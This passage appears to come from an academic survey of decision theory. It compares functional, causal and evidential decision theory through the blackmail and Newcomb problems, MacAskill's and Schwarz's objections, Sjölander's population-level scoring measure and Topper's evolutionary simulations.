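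Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which that dependence is weak. A blackmailer can start a program that will cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, she wrongly predicts that an agent who would refuse will pay. An agent who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat and knowing that the blackmailer made a mistake. At an error rate above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

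| Situation | Rule with the best expected result before any observation | Best act given what the agent now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes |
| Hitchhiker in the city | Pay the driver | Keep the money |
| Blackmail with 0.09% error | Refuse | Pay |
| Bomb in Left | Take Left | Take Right |
| Original Newcomb problem | Take one box | EDT: one box; CDT: both boxes |

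FDT and updateless EDT follow the middle column, while ordinary CDT and EDT follow the last column. In the original Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing that reveals the forecast, so judging her by what she now knows doesn't decide between EDT and CDT.

Schwarz proposes asking which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. This test favours the last column. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on it than selfish FDT agents, because we compare agents who hold the same letter or see the same full box. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doesn't think this shows that their theory is correct. He also says he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

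To support the opposite view, Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think everyone should be glad if she follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be strange, they say, to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill answers that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. If long-dead predictors have filled the boxes and the parent can't see inside, the parent should hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If the parent knows what the boxes contain and she doesn't, the parent should hope that she follows CDT.

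### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill also suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, which people use to choose. Similarly, checkmate determines who wins a chess game, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares usually seem to be recommending a decision procedure when they say that FDT agents achieve more utility.

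If so, MacAskill argues, no simple theory is likely to win. The best procedure depends on the world, and in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better. For real people, the best procedure would consist mostly of rough shortcuts, since working out the expected utility of every option would take years. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to everything an agent might evaluate, including her acts, her character and her habits. He can then say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but that being a cooperative person is still best if others can tell what she is like or she will play again.

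Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this division. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises an agent to replace it before future predictors study her, but to keep using it in problems already under way. They note that some causalists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. MacAskill's version makes the inconsistency easier to accept, since he can praise a disposition and criticise the act it produces. But someone building an agent has to choose its disposition, and the one MacAskill praises would lead to acts that he considers irrational.

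Schwarz suggests that the builder could change what the agent wants and leave her decision theory alone. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in to blackmail, and one who cares as much about her twin as about herself cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Given those desires, CDT recommends both choices. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

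### A policy-maker's measure

Sjölander complains that decision theorists say which theory performs better without defining performance. He takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education or regulation. Let *D* be the theory a person follows. The score of a theory *d* is the average utility that would result if everyone followed it:

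E(U | do(*D* = *d*))

He compares EDT and CDT with his own theory, *personal decision theory* (PDT). He defines both EDT and CDT as maximising an average over the population, EDT by conditioning on the act and CDT by intervening on it. Under PDT, each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for herself.

His results assume that people have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads people to perform. The second assumption would fail if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

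Sjölander proves three theorems. Given correct models, all followers of EDT perform the same act, as do all followers of CDT, because both theories rely on averages over the population. Under both assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including EDT. PDT scores at least as high as every theory, including those that lead different people to different acts.

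Suppose, for example, that 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the other 40% the reverse. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, and the average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed PDT, each person would choose what suited her, and the average would be 1.

This advantage comes largely from the first assumption. A correct model under PDT specifies the exact outcome of each act for the agent who has the model, while a correct model under CDT specifies only averages. People who know exactly how each option would turn out for them and pick the best can hardly do worse than anyone else. Most causalists would also let an agent use what she knows about herself, as in the formula that conditions on her observations. Sjölander suspects some of them already had something like PDT in mind.

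The comparison between CDT and EDT is also not fully independent of CDT. If a theory leads everyone to perform act *a* and has no other effect on utility, its score is E(U | do(*a*)), which CDT maximises by definition. The theorem makes this connection precise, but an evidentialist who rejects that quantity as a guide to choosing has no new reason to accept it.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if an agent's theory influences the forecast. In Sjölander's graph, the predictor may rely on background facts such as age and education, but an arrow also runs from the agent's theory to the forecast, perhaps because her theory shows in her eye movements or neural activity. CDT and PDT recommend both boxes. EDT recommends one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if people follow CDT, minus the probability that it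 does so if they follow EDT. Everyone who follows CDT gains the small sum, *x*, but is less likely by Δ to find the large one, *z*:

Score of CDT − score of EDT = *x* − Δ*z*

CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ is below *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. The same holds for PDT if the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either theory. If a predictor reads people's reasoning with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 higher. MacAskill's predictor knows only whether people are Scottish or English. Teaching people a new theory doesn't change their nationality, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

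Sjölander doesn't score FDT separately. But if the predictor treats theories alike whenever they recommend the same act, any theory that makes everyone take one box gets the same score as EDT. A theory that recommends choosing at random can sometimes do better. For example, if the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability *p*² for someone who takes both boxes with probability *p*, the best value of *p* is 0.0005, which beats always taking one box by 25 cents on average.

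This measure is explicit, and it doesn't always favour the same side. But it isn't neutral, because do(*D* = *d*) is an intervention. An evidentialist could instead score each theory by E(U | *D* = *d*), the average utility of the people who actually follow it. If education influences both which theory people follow and what the predictor forecasts, EDT's followers could be richer even when Δ is 0. Choosing between these scores means choosing again between intervening and conditioning, this time on theories rather than acts. An evidentialist might also object that EDT's followers in this model rely on correlations from a mixed population. If everyone adopted EDT, nobody would take both boxes, and a forecast based on nationality would no longer match what people do.

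A two-boxer can accept the measure. A policy-maker who follows CDT would promote one-boxing whenever Δ exceeds 0.001, just as an agent who follows CDT would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction.

### Theories in competition

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to settle the matter by experiment. He simulated populations in which agents following different theories played games for points. After each generation of 100 rounds, he replaced 1% of the agents with copies of others. Low scorers were more likely to be replaced and high scorers more likely to be copied, so successful theories spread. Another 0.1% of the agents changed type at random.

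In his prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 7 points each and two defectors receive 4 each. If only one player defects, she receives 10 and the other receives 1. The population begins with equal numbers of agents who always cooperate, CDT agents and FDT agents. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. CDT agents always defect. FDT agents work out that they should cooperate if the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents earn an average of 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for those who always cooperate.

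FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also took over when CDT agents initially outnumbered them about nine to one, but only if the random changes of type continued. When Topper reduced the signal's accuracy to 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. FDT agents began to win at an accuracy of about 65%.

The second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 points and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents leave the smaller prize when both boxes are full, and they quickly displaced the CDT agents. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT agents dominated in three of six runs, and the least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time.

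In the third game, players guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, which range from 0 to 100. An FDT agent assumes that all other FDT agents will make the same guess as she does. A CDT agent predicts the average from the other types' guesses and leaves out other CDT agents. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly the expected target, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

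Topper's design choices for the games explain much of this. He left out EDT, which also recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, he stipulated that FDT agents who receive the same signal act alike, so the simulation doesn't test whether they are right to assume that they do. He concedes that even in a population of only FDT agents, an agent would defect after a wrong signal, although she could be certain that her opponent also followed FDT. He also admits that his CDT agents in the guessing game are rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to predict what other CDT agents will guess while regarding their guesses as independent of her own.

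Selection by average score also assumes an answer to when a choice should be judged, because each agent enters the transparent Newcomb problem before the predictor has acted, and her descendants inherit the benefit of being predictable. A causalist already expects one-boxers to prosper under those conditions. Agents who would take Left in Bomb would spread too, because they would save $100 each time and no simulated population would be large enough to include an agent who burned.

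The prisoner's dilemma results don't require FDT. Agents do well there by recognising their own type and cooperating with it, whatever their reasons. If CDT agents had a recognisable signal of their own and cared about the points of opponents who displayed it as much as their own points, they would cooperate with those opponents and defect against the rest. If they replaced the FDT agents, they would earn the same 6.8 points. CDT agents who cared this much about every opponent's points would always cooperate, and so would do as badly as Topper's unconditional cooperators.
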